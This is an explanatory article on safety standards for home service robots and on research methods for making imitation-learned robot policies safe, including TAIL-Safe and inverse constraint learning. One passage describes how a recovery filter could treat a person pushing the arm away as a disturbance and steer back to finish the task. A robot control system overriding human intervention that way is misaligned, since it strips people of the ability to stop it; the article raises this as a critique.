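ISO 13482 covers robots that provide services outside industry. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, applies to robots for people of any age or ability and is meant to reduce risk to "an acceptable level". ISO acknowledged at the time that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for impacts such as collisions. It suggested that later editions might include fuller data for children, older people and pregnant women.

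A revision is under way. The draft that ISO sent out for a vote, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers personal and professional service robots. It gives definitions that depend explicitly on context:

- A hazardous force is one that creates an unacceptable risk, and ISO defines hazardous speed in the same way.
- An allowed contact is any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits.

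These definitions suit robots with very different users, but an engineer has to decide what risk is acceptable, and for whom, before turning them into a constraint. According to the draft, the numbers in some of the older standards it cites may also not fit the robot's users, especially older people and children.

The two versions also differ on what counts as harm. The 2014 edition mainly concerns people but includes pets and property where appropriate, whereas the 2024 draft limits its scope "primarily to human safety". A robot spilling milk on a laptop without hurting anyone could count as a safety matter under the 2014 edition but might not under the draft.

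ISO registered the final draft of the revision for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as in the approval phase, and it had not yet replaced the 2014 edition. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents criticism of the revision by Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The revision deals with identifying hazards, assessing risks and different scenarios of use. Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and includes no enforcement mechanisms that could address the complexities of people and robots working together.

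The complaint seems fair for close collaboration but too strong for the document as a whole. The 2024 draft has sections on verification for most hazards, and an annex with an example of how to evaluate braking distance. Braking distance is straightforward to measure, but it is much harder to devise a test for whether a robot safely hands a hot drink to someone whose hands shake.

IEC's draft *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) covers the foreseeable hazards that robotic household appliances pose to everyone who encounters them indoors. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early working draft from April 2026, is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots, similar to the universal core of built-in limits on collisions, forces and joints. But it excludes dangerous loads such as acids, and surroundings with specific hygiene requirements. A household robot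 that wipes the counter after someone has prepared raw chicken may therefore need rules beyond a common standard.

The safety standard that applies to a robot can depend on where it is used. An ISO committee draft on industrial mobile robots excludes robots in non-industrial settings and refers to ISO 13482 for those. Moving the same robot from a warehouse into a home could therefore change its safety requirements.

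### When the end-user keeps adding tasks

Safety standards generally assume an intended use. The manufacturer states what the machine is for, then assesses the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Both are fairly easy to describe for a robot that welds car doors, but less clear for one whose owner teaches it to fold towels, then to carry soup, then to pour bleach into a bucket.

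Under ISO 10218's definitions, each of these would probably be a new application, because an application includes the workpieces and the task program. For a robot that learns by imitation, the policy is the closest thing to a task program. A factory that changed an application this much would assess it again, but in a home nobody is responsible for doing that. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 makes the manufacturer and supplier responsible for meeting its requirements, but neither knows what the owner will later teach the robot.

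The draft applies to robots with multiple intended uses, but assessors can check every use only if the list is finite. Even a short list grows quickly when safety depends on context. For example, twenty tasks, thirty objects, five rooms and four kinds of people give 12,000 combinations. Many would be equivalent or impossible, but someone would have to identify them.

Large general-purpose policies make it harder to tie safety criteria to a particular application. *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, a newsletter commentary from Autonomous Intelligence, contrasts eight years of standards work, which tied safety to the application, with robot models sold mainly on not being tied to one. Its example is Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, in which a single trained model controls three different robot bodies. The contrast is real, but it doesn't show that the standards are wrong.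 A policy that works on many robots can still cause different harm on each, which is a reason to assess applications separately.

The concept of foreseeable misuse doesn't settle which tasks a manufacturer must assess. A company that advertises a robot as able to learn any task can foresee that someone will teach it to carry boiling water, but if every task counts as foreseeable, the company has to assess them all. Limiting the assessment to advertised tasks would miss much of what owners will do.

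The manufacturer can restrict the robot's use. For example, it could limit the robot to loads under a kilogram, keep it out of the children's bedroom, and forbid hot or corrosive liquids. Such limits are common in engineering, and the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a section on limiting the space in which a robot may operate. They make assessment possible again because the assessor can look for the worst case within the limits instead of examining every task.

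How well a restriction works depends on whether the robot can check it. A robot can weigh a load, measure its own speed and recognise the boundary of a room, but it can't reliably tell bleach from lemonade in an unlabelled bottle. A ban on corrosive liquids therefore depends on the owner following the manual. Some owners won't, and manufacturers have to consider misuse they can foresee. Restrictions also make the robot less useful. If it won't carry hot soup, it gives little help to an older adult who bought it because carrying soup had become difficult.

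A more promising restriction allows the task but requires a safer way of doing it. The manufacturer could require the robot to carry liquids only in a jar or other container with a locking lid, and to check the lid before lifting. The lid makes a spill less likely, whether the jar holds water or solvent and no matter who is nearby. The robot would then need to know less about its context, but it still couldn't be taught to pour.

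## Safety defined as reliable completion of the learned task

Ahmed and colleagues try to define safety without naming any constraints. They look for the region of states from which a policy reliably finishes its task, and they call the policy safe inside that region. The same definition applies to sorting candy and carrying soup. However, it measures only reliability, and a robot that reliably finishes its task can still cause harm.

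### The execution guarantee

A policy has an execution guarantee from a region $\mathcal{S}$ if a robot that starts there and follows the policy succeeds at the policy's highest attainable rate. Ahmed and colleagues call this a "fundamental safety assurance" that every policy learned by imitation should have. In practice, they take the highest attainable rate to be the best one they observe under conditions like those of the demonstrations. A policy that succeeds at most 60% of the time could therefore satisfy the definition by reaching that rate.

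Their formula promises more than that. Let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{goal}}$ be the set of states in which the task is complete, such as those where the gripper holds the right candy. Then

$$x(t) \in \mathcal{S} \;\text{ for all } t \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x(t') \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{goal}} \;\text{ for some } t' > 0.$$

A robot that stays in the region must eventually reach the goal, which means success in every run.

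To find the region, Ahmed and colleagues reason that a policy will probably work wherever the camera shows the goal and the image resembles the ones in the demonstrations. The camera sits on the gripper, so each gripper pose (three numbers for position and four for orientation) has its own view. The construction has five steps:

1. Take each pose in the demonstrations, shift it around the target object and tilt it slightly, to get many candidate poses that nobody demonstrated. The sampling is denser near the object.
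2. Render what the camera would show from each candidate pose. The method uses Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can then draw it from new viewpoints.
3. Score visibility. The score is highest when the object appears at the image centre $(c_u, c_v)$, and falls as its image position $(u,v)$ moves away: $\text{FOV}(x) = \exp\!\big(-[(u-c_u)^2+(v-c_v)^2]/\sigma^2\big)$. It is zero if the object is out of view.
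4. Score recognisability. The policy's own vision network turns the rendered image into 512 numbers. The method computes how far these lie from the numbers for the demonstration images, relative to how much those images vary among themselves (the Mahalanobis distance $D$), and sets $\text{RECOG}(x) = \exp(-D^2/2)$.
5. Multiply the two scores to get $h(x) = \text{FOV}(x)\cdot\text{RECOG}(x)$. The region $\mathcal{S}$ consists of the poses with $h(x) \ge 0$.

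The last step can't work as written. A product of two scores between 0 and 1 is never negative, so every candidate pose would belong to the region. The function needs a threshold, such as $h(x) = \text{FOV}(x)\cdot\text{RECOG}(x) - \tau$, where $\tau$ determines the size of the region. The recognisability score also needs rescaling. With 512 numbers per image, $D^2$ averages 512 even over the demonstration images, so a typical one would score $e^{-256}$, practically zero. The software presumably handles both problems, since the method improved success in the experiments.

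### Nagumo's condition

The next problem is keeping the gripper in the region. Ahmed and colleagues use a result that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in German in 1942, and which Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, made available in English. Nagumo asked when a solution of a differential equation that starts in a set will stay there. Roughly, at every point on the set's boundary, the motion must point into the set or along its edge. For a barrier function $h$, which is zero on the boundary, Ames and colleagues write the condition as

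$$\dot h(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } h(x) = 0.$$

Nagumo's equations had no control input. Later mathematicians extended the idea to systems that have one, requiring only that some available action point inward. Ahmed and colleagues assume the arm can move in any direction, so an inward action always exists. The barrier rule from the table-edge example extends Nagumo's condition from the boundary to the whole set, so a safety filter can begin correcting early.

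The recovery controller is a filter of this kind. It changes the policy's action $u_\pi$ to

$$a' = \arg\min_u \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top u \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

This is the standard form, but Ahmed and colleagues print the inequality as $\nabla h(x)^\top u \le \alpha h(x)$, which conflicts with their earlier statement that $h$ must increase at the boundary. This is probably a misprint, since on the boundary, where $h = 0$, it would allow the gripper to leave the region but not to move back into it.

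### What happened on the Franka arm

Ahmed and colleagues tested two policies, Diffusion Policy and a variant called Crossway Diffusion, on a simulated lifting task and on candy sorting with a Franka arm, a common research robot. They ran each combination in three batches of different sizes. The ranges below cover the three batches:

| Task | Policy | Success alone | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
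| Real, clear table | Diffusion Policy | 65–70% | 84–85% |
| Real, clear table | Crossway Diffusion | 55–62% | 85–87% |
| Real, other candies present | Diffusion Policy | 65–70% | 86% |
| Real, other candies present | Crossway Diffusion | 50–60% | 82–84% |
| Simulated, clear | Diffusion Policy | 40–70% | 98–99% |
| Simulated, clear | Crossway Diffusion | 91–93% | 100% |
| Simulated, similar object present | Diffusion Policy | 75–80% | 92–93% |
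| Simulated, similar object present | Crossway Diffusion | 48–52% | 78–80% |

The recovery controller also raised success rates when the real robot started from an unfamiliar position, was knocked off course and met new objects. The policies succeeded in 42–51% of runs without it and 80–84% with it.

The method produces large gains without retraining, but they fit the definition badly. Ahmed and colleagues use the policy's best rate without recovery as the reference, and say that matching or exceeding it confirms the guarantee. If 70% was the maximum for Diffusion Policy in the clear simulated scene, the 98% reached with recovery is impossible. If the maximum instead applies to the policy and the recovery controller together, nobody knows it before running the test, and any result would confirm the guarantee.

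The formula doesn't fit either. With recovery, 13–18% of real runs still failed, even though Ahmed and colleagues describe the corrected paths as staying entirely inside the region, so staying inside it evidently wasn't enough. One likely reason, which they acknowledge, is that the method doesn't check whether the gripper can grasp the object.

The argument has a more basic gap, which is that a robot can stay inside the safe set without completing its task. If the gripper hovers 10 centimetres above the candy forever, the candy stays in the middle of the image, the view stays familiar, and $h$ stays high, but the robot never picks anything up. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction between safety (bad things don't happen) and what theorists now call liveness (good things eventually happen) to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1977. Nagumo's condition can establish that the gripper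 never leaves a set, but reaching the goal is a liveness property and needs a separate argument about what the policy does inside the set.

### TAIL-Safe

Ahmed and Begum presented a revised method, TAIL-Safe, in July 2026. They call its aim task success assurance, meaning that the robot will carry out the task as it learned it from the demonstrations. A robot should not start the task without this assurance. With it, for instance, a robot would never break a glass because of a failed grasp.

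TAIL-Safe keeps visibility and recognisability and adds graspability, which measures how closely the gripper's pose after the next action would match a good grasp. A small neural network called WeightNet combines the scores:

$$h(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, s_i(s,a) - \tau$$

The weights $w_i$, which sum to 1, must change during the task because the gripper blocks its own camera when it closes on a candy. Losing sight of the candy is therefore normal during the grasp but a bad sign during the approach. With equal weights, the score classified none of 152 successful runs as safe. WeightNet classified all 152 as safe and flagged 116 of 118 failed runs. Its threshold $\tau$, which it learns from data, lets $h$ become negative.

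A good score now doesn't rule out trouble later, so Ahmed and Begum train a second network, the Q-function, to predict the worst score still to come. They work backwards through each recorded run. The last step gets $+1$ if the task succeeded and $-1$ if it failed, and every earlier step gets

$$y_t = \min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\; \gamma\, y_{t+1}\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

Three short invented runs show the effect:

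| Scores $h$ along the run | Outcome | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | Success | 0.40 |
| 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 | Success | −0.20 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | Failure | −0.98 |

A single bad moment or a failure at the end makes all earlier steps negative. The final label largely fixes the hovering problem, because a run that hovers until time runs out ends with $-1$.

Ahmed and Begum collect failures for the Q-function in a digital copy of the workspace, to avoid risking the real arm. They build the copy from about 100 photographs using Gaussian splatting, which takes around 20 minutes. They then run the policy in the copy about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 centimetres, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of these runs fail. Collecting the runs and training the Q-function takes less than three more hours.

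When the robot is working, TAIL-Safe leaves the policy's action alone as long as $Q \ge 0$. Otherwise it nudges the action in the direction in which $Q$ rises fastest:

$$a^{(k+1)} = a^{(k)} + 0.05\, \frac{\nabla_a Q}{\|\nabla_a Q\|}$$

It clips the result to what the arm can do and repeats the step, an average of 2.3 times, until $Q$ is no longer negative. It halts if $Q$ is still negative after ten attempts.

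This only works if $Q$ has a usable slope, so training limits how abruptly $Q$ can change and shapes it into a hill that peaks at the actions from successful runs. In a test from 200 unsafe states, recovery succeeded 20% of the time with neither measure, 35% with only the limit on abrupt changes, and 100% with both. Ahmed and Begum describe the procedure as a heuristic adaptation of Nagumo's condition. They have no model of how the robot and objects move, so they can't show that the corrected motion points into the safe set and claim only empirical assurance.

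### How far to trust the 100%

Ahmed and Begum tested candy picking and a longer pick-and-place task, with 200 simulated and 50 real runs per task and condition. The policy succeeded in 20–25% of runs on its own and in 100% with TAIL-Safe, both in simulation and on the real arm. The test conditions were probably harder than those in the training runs, where the policy succeeded about 60% of the time on its own.

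Some of the reported rates don't correspond to whole numbers of runs. A 25.0% success rate in 50 real runs would mean 12.5 successes, and 23.3% of 200 is 46.6. The earlier paper has the same problem, since 87% of 50 runs is 43.5. These figures may be averages over repeated batches, or errors. On the project's website, Ahmed and Begum describe the real-robot result more cautiously, saying that the policy completed the task in every "recoverable" episode. If unrecoverable runs were excluded, the 100% success rate is weaker evidence of reliability.

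Even taken at face value, 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. That rate may be acceptable when the robot is handling candy, but in the invented example of the older adult's home, the limit is one spill in 15,000 carries.

The assurance also applies only near the training conditions. Ahmed and Begum limit it to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their demonstrated positions, in lighting that keeps them visible. People rarely put a cup back that precisely, so an owner would have to either mark its place on the counter or train the robot on a much wider range of positions. The method currently covers deterministic policies, and the tests used rigid objects on a table.

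If the filter is meant to prevent harm, its error rates matter more than its successes. On held-out data, the Q-function classified 0.84% of unsafe states as safe, but another table in the paper shows no such errors among 18,844 unsafe states, so the actual rate is unclear. The digital copy reproduces the scene's appearance and the arm's motion, but not friction or contact forces. It had predicted success in 8% of real grasp failures.

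TAIL-Safe may also react too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Ahmed and Begum report an average warning of 410 milliseconds before failure in one part of their paper and 23 milliseconds in another. The robot receives 20 commands a second, so 23 milliseconds is less than half the time between two commands. The water-carrying arm described by Tsai and colleagues took 730 milliseconds to stop, which is longer than either warning.

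### Comparisons with other detectors

Ahmed and Begum compared TAIL-Safe with three simpler methods on 480 recorded candy-picking runs. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a random unsafe state as more dangerous than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection score | Unsafe actions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five policies | 0.525 | 0% |
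| Learned barrier function | 0.987 | 6.9% |
| Current score $h$ alone | 0.999 | no correction method |
| TAIL-Safe | 0.999 | 100% |

Disagreement between policies failed because policies trained on the same demonstrations tended to make the same mistake. The learned barrier function detected danger well, but it was nearly flat across the unsafe region and gave no direction for recovery. The current score did as well as TAIL-Safe overall, but worse in states that looked fine and led to a later failure.

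The last column favours TAIL-Safe, because Ahmed and Begum judged each correction by whether their own Q-function rated the new action as safe. The barrier function might have looked better if they had run its corrections on the robot and counted completed tasks.

TAIL-Safe's developers haven't yet compared it with more advanced failure detectors. One of these, Sentinel, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), checks whether a policy's successive plans agree with each other. It also uses a vision-language model (a general-purpose AI model that takes images and text and answers in text) to assess whether the task is progressing. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a detector that learns from successful runs and has a statistical bound on false alarms, but not on missed failures. *SAFE* uses one detector for many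 tasks, including tasks that weren't in its training data.

All of these look for signs that the task will fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues) makes the assumption behind this fairly explicit when it describes unsafe behaviour as "leading to task failure". Unsafe behaviour sometimes does lead to failure, but a robot can also cause damage and carry on with the task.

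### Reliable robots that cause harm

*Task Success is not Enough* (2024) describes a robot that pours orange juice for a guest. It spills some on the table on the way to the cup, pours the rest in and withdraws. This counts as a good run under the execution guarantee because the robot completed the task. In Ahmed and colleagues' original method, the state consists of seven numbers for the gripper's pose, and none of them changes when juice lands on the table. The spilled jar, their own example of a context-dependent danger, wouldn't count as a safety failure if the robot still delivered the jar.

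TAIL-Safe might detect the puddle, because the puddle makes the camera image less familiar. But it would respond to a new tablecloth in much the same way, and it might miss a puddle of clear water.

The definition works less well when the task itself is harmful. If the robot that someone taught to leave the laundry basket at the top of the stairs goes from a 25% success rate to 100%, it leaves the basket there four times as often.

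Safety engineers have long warned against treating reliability as safety. A column in Communications of the ACM, by an engineer with nearly 40 years in the field, gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it is more dangerous in the mall. The columnist has examined hundreds of accidents involving software and found none in which the software wrongly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirements were at fault. For a robot that learns by imitation, the demonstrations serve as the requirements, and TAIL-Safe checks only whether the robot will meet them.

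Experiments have found harm in successful runs. In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) trained policies to put objects in a basket in simulation and counted the runs with a collision, a drop, or an object knocked over or moved. Their best policy succeeded in 99.2% of runs and caused harm by this measure in 30.4%. Since 0.8% of runs failed, at least 29.6% were both successful and harmful. Much of this harm may have been trivial, because bumping the table counts. In a small test on a real arm, Fan and colleagues found safety violations in 4 of 26 successful runs.

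Still, reliability does seem to prevent some harm. When Navasardyan and colleagues increased the training data from about 12,000 to 47,000 time steps, success rose from 83.2% to 99.0%, and the share of harmful runs fell from 47.2% to 30.7%. Across 18,000 simulated runs, Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that successful runs were also more often unsafe under weaker policies, at 37.5% for ACT compared with 12.5% for its strongest baseline. A robot that fumbles a cup is likely to fail the task and make a mess, so preventing the fumble improves both reliability and safety.

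However, the benefit seems to reach a limit. Fan and colleagues tested five policies on the same kitchen tasks. Success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. In Navasardyan and colleagues' experiment, when data was scarce, training on cleaner runs rather than any successful runs reduced the share of runs that caused harm from 40.1% to 31.9%. With the most data, that share was about 30% regardless of how they chose the training runs.

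The definition can also count harmless behaviour as unsafe. A robot that stops and leaves a piece of candy on the table has failed at its task but harmed nobody. For a robot that fetches medication, stopping could be dangerous. Whether a failure matters depends on the task, but the execution guarantee was meant to apply regardless of the task.

Defining safety as reliable task completion can also make it harder for people to intervene. To test recovery, Ahmed and Begum pushed the gripper off course by hand and with a controller, and the TAIL-Safe filter steered it back and let the policy finish. In one demonstration, the filter locked the controller during the recovery. If someone pushes the arm away because it is about to pour soup into the wrong bowl, the filter could treat that push as a disturbance and correct it too. A home robot would need another way for people to stop it, and that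 should take priority over finishing the task.

### Adding criteria for each task

Ahmed and Begum don't claim to cover every kind of harm. They describe task success assurance as a "basic safety assurance", and say that engineers can add task-specific criteria to $h$ without changing the rest of the method. This reply is reasonable, because dropping a glass is a real danger and their approach reduces it without asking the end-user to write any rules.

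The mathematics does allow such additions. If $c(s,a) \le 0$ means that the robot isn't spilling, an engineer could replace $h$ with

$$h'(s,a) = \min\big(h(s,a),\, -c(s,a)\big).$$

The backward calculation would then mark every step that leads to a spill as unsafe, even if the robot still completes the task. Using the minimum matters because if the engineer added the new criterion to WeightNet's weighted sum instead, a clear view and a good grip could offset a spill.

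Supplying $c$ is harder because the robot would need some way to detect a spill, and the digital copy would need to simulate liquids so that the Q-function could learn what leads to one. Someone would also have to decide that spilling matters in this kitchen, with this liquid. Ahmed and Begum leave extracting task-specific criteria to future work.

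## Inferring constraints from the shortcuts a demonstrator avoids

TAIL-Safe leaves task-specific safety criteria to engineers, but the demonstrations may contain evidence about them. Suppose, as before, that the demonstrator keeps a cup at least 10 centimetres from the table's edge in every demonstration. If the shortest path to the sink runs along the edge and the demonstrator took a longer one every time, they probably had a reason to avoid the edge.

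Inverse constraint learning infers unstated constraints from demonstrations that satisfied them. If an available action would have earned more reward and the demonstrator didn't take it, it was probably forbidden. A policy counts as safe if it respects the constraints that the demonstrator gave up reward to satisfy. Under this definition, a spill can be a safety failure even if the robot delivers the cup, provided that the demonstrators gave up reward to avoid spilling.

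### What the learner has to assume

The inference rests on three assumptions:

1. The learner knows the reward. Otherwise it can't tell which alternatives were better. If it assumes that people want the shortest path, but the demonstrator prefers wide, smooth turns, it may infer an obstacle at every corner.
2. The demonstrator is close to optimal. Someone who walks around a rug out of habit looks the same as someone avoiding a slippery rug.
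3. Every demonstration is safe. If the demonstrator cuts across the rug even once, the learner concludes that the rug is allowed.

The learner also needs to know which alternatives were physically possible, and this depends on the robot's dynamics.

Even if all of this holds, a robot can infer a constraint only if the demonstrator sometimes passes up a shortcut to obey it. Someone who carries blankets from the dryer to a cupboard has no reason to pass the space heater, so the robot can't learn from their demonstrations that a blanket mustn't go on the heater.

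### Two routes to the same place

Scobee and Sastry (2019) express the reasoning in terms of probability in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the demonstrator never picks a route that breaks a constraint, and picks any other route $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is the route's total reward. Among the allowed routes, those with lower reward are therefore possible but less likely.

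Take a grid on which each step costs 1, so that $R$ is minus the length of the route. One route to the goal takes 4 steps and crosses a cell X. The other takes 6 steps and avoids X. Without any constraint, the probability of the longer route is

$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}} \approx 0.12.$$

If X is forbidden, only the longer route remains, so its probability is 1. Suppose five demonstrations all take the longer route. The probability of this is $0.12^5$, or about 0.000025, without the constraint and 1 with it, so the demonstrations are about 40,000 times more likely if X is forbidden.

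This factor depends heavily on how closely the demonstrator follows the optimal route. Scobee and Sastry's full model uses $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$, where a small $\beta$ describes a demonstrator who pays little attention to length. With $\beta = 0.1$, the longer route has a probability of 0.45 even without a constraint, and the same five demonstrations favour the constraint by a factor of only 54.

### Why the learner forbids too much

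Suppose a third route takes 8 steps and crosses a harmless cell Y. The demonstrator seldom takes this route, because it is longer.

| Forbidden cells | Probability of the 6-step route | Probability of five such demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| Y | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| X | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| X and Y | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding both cells explains the demonstrations best, although Y is safe. The same thing happens in general. The probability of a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, given a set of forbidden cells $C$ that none of them enters, is

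$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)}.$$

The constraint affects only $Z(C)$. Forbidding another unvisited cell either removes some routes from the sum or leaves it unchanged, so it can never lower the probability of the demonstrations. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) conclude that the most likely constraint is the one that minimizes $Z(C)$ while allowing every demonstration. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of cells and actions, the best answer is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

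A simpler method reaches much the same answer without using a reward. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) treats the region that the demonstrations cover as the safe set, and fits a boundary around the demonstrated states separately for each time step. When the robot gets close to the boundary, it tries small movements to get back towards the middle, and halts if it can't. In a simulated pushing task, this reduced collisions by 83% but also reduced performance by 35%. On a surgical robot tracing a line on moving gauze, it reduced collisions from 76% to 12% of runs and raised task completion from 24% to 52%. The remaining 36% of runs halted.

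The method makes these large gains with very little information, but in the example it would treat X, Y and every other cell off the 6-step route alike. A learner that knows the reward can tell that the evidence against X is far stronger than the evidence against Y, because only X lies on a shortcut. The learner needs a way to use this difference and stop adding constraints after X.

### Stopping before everything is forbidden

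One remedy, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is an objective that subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set from the benefit of explaining the demonstrations better. Checking every combination of constraints is usually impractical, so Scobee and Sastry add them one at a time. Each round forbids the single state, action or feature that rules out the largest share of the probability of the routes still allowed. With two constraints, this greedy search is guaranteed to rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair.

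The search stops when another constraint barely improves the match between the predicted routes and the demonstrated ones. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. In the three-route example, the divergence falls by 2.02 when the learner forbids X and by a further 0.13 when the learner also forbids Y. With a stopping threshold of 0.5, the learner would correctly forbid only X. Scobee and Sastry found that 0.1 worked well in their simulated grid, but with that threshold the learner would also forbid Y here.

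More demonstrations help the robot avoid wrongly inferring that Y is forbidden. If only X is forbidden, 12% of demonstrations should cross Y. The chance that none do is 53% after five demonstrations but only 8% after twenty, and the first one that crosses Y rules out the false constraint on Y.

Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot wide and learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method then found the obstacle, but it didn't mark every cell the obstacle covered, and it wrongly forbade three other cells. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but might have added more false constraints. For a home robot, a missed cell could mean a collision, and a false one could block the only path through a narrow kitchen.

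Stocking and colleagues generally recommend comparing candidate regions of equal size, because a larger forbidden region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's imperfect choices. Their method divides a continuous space into cells, which works for a pendulum with two state variables and 100 cells. With ten cells per variable, a seven-joint arm would need 10 million cells for its joint angles alone. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* avoids the grid by using deep reinforcement learning to model which routes a demonstrator would take, then sampling routes from the model. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood.

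### Sampling routes that should have been better

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a stricter rule. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, any better-scoring route that the robot could physically follow between the same start and goal must break an unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

To find such routes, they use a procedure called hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one cheaper route, changes it by a random amount in a random direction while keeping it cheaper than the demonstration, and repeats. They then look for a labelling of the cells that fits all the routes. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The labels must satisfy

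$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper route}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

Every cell on a demonstration is safe, and every cheaper route contains at least one unsafe cell.

Suppose the 4-step route crosses a cell W as well as X. The learner can infer that at least one of them is unsafe, but not which. If another demonstration passes through W, W is safe and X must be unsafe. The 8-step route is longer than the demonstrations, so it gives no information about Y. The method leaves Y undecided, whereas maximum likelihood would forbid it.

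*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes a method that labels each state guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or unsure. A solver first assumes that the state is safe. If no constraint fits the data under that assumption, the state is guaranteed unsafe. If no constraint fits when the solver assumes that the state is unsafe, it is guaranteed safe. If some constraint fits under each assumption, the method labels the state unsure. These labels seem useful for a home robot, which could treat unsure states with caution or ask the owner about them.

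The 2019 method also replaces the grid with simple shapes, such as boxes. The learner can then draw conclusions about states that none of the routes pass through, because a box that fits the data may have to contain them. The guarantees hold only if the learner allows for enough boxes. The data can't show how many are enough, because a demonstrator may never have gone near some part of the hazard.

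Both methods can handle imperfect demonstrators, but they can then infer less from each demonstration. If a demonstration's cost may exceed that of the best safe route by up to a fraction $\delta$, the learner can only use alternatives whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$. In the two-route example, a tolerance of 25% sets the limit at 4.8 steps, so the 4-step route still counts as evidence. A tolerance of 50%, which people doing housework could easily require, lowers the limit to 4 steps, so the 4-step route no longer counts and the learner learns nothing about X.

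### Using the conditions for an optimum

A third family of methods asks whether small changes to the demonstration would have improved it. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations that the best solution to a constrained problem must satisfy, under some technical assumptions. Leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics, they are

$$-\nabla r + \lambda \nabla c = 0,\qquad c \le 0,\qquad \lambda \ge 0,\qquad \lambda c = 0.$$

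Here $r$ is the reward and $c \le 0$ is the constraint. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint limits the demonstrator's reward. The last condition means that the constraint can limit the reward only at its boundary, where $c = 0$.

Suppose a demonstrator slides a cup along a shelf, and the best place for it is 10 centimetres along. The reward for leaving it at $x$ centimetres is $-(x-10)^2$. The cup may not go past an unknown limit $\theta$, so the constraint is $c = x - \theta \le 0$. If the demonstrator stops at 7 centimetres, the stationarity condition becomes $2(7-10)+\lambda = 0$, which gives $\lambda = 6$. Since $\lambda$ is positive, the cup must be at the limit, so $\theta = 7$. If the demonstrator had gone to 10 centimetres, $\lambda$ would be zero and the limit could be anywhere from 10 centimetres onwards.

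This approach needs very little data and no search for better routes, and the demonstration only has to be better than slight variations of it. It has generally required a differentiable model of the robot's dynamics and a formula for the constraint with only a few unknown numbers.

### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to remove these two requirements. Reinforcement-learning methods for constraint inference can already work without them, but those methods usually need the robot to explore, or a second set of recordings that may include violations. Counterfactual KKT learns the constraint from safe demonstrations and a known reward, in four steps:

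1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. Train another to estimate how much reward the demonstrator would still collect from a given state.
2. Take stretches of 24 actions from the demonstrations and make 64 randomly altered versions of each. Use the first network to predict where each version would lead.
3. Keep the altered versions that would have earned more than the demonstrator's own actions, counting the estimated reward still to come.
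4. Train a third network to represent the constraint. Training pushes its value above zero, meaning unsafe, on the versions from step 3, and fits it to the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

A short proof justifies the third step, assuming that the demonstrator is optimal and both predictions are exact. If an altered stretch were safe throughout, the demonstrator could have earned more by following it and then continuing in the best safe way. That contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, so the altered stretch must break the constraint somewhere.

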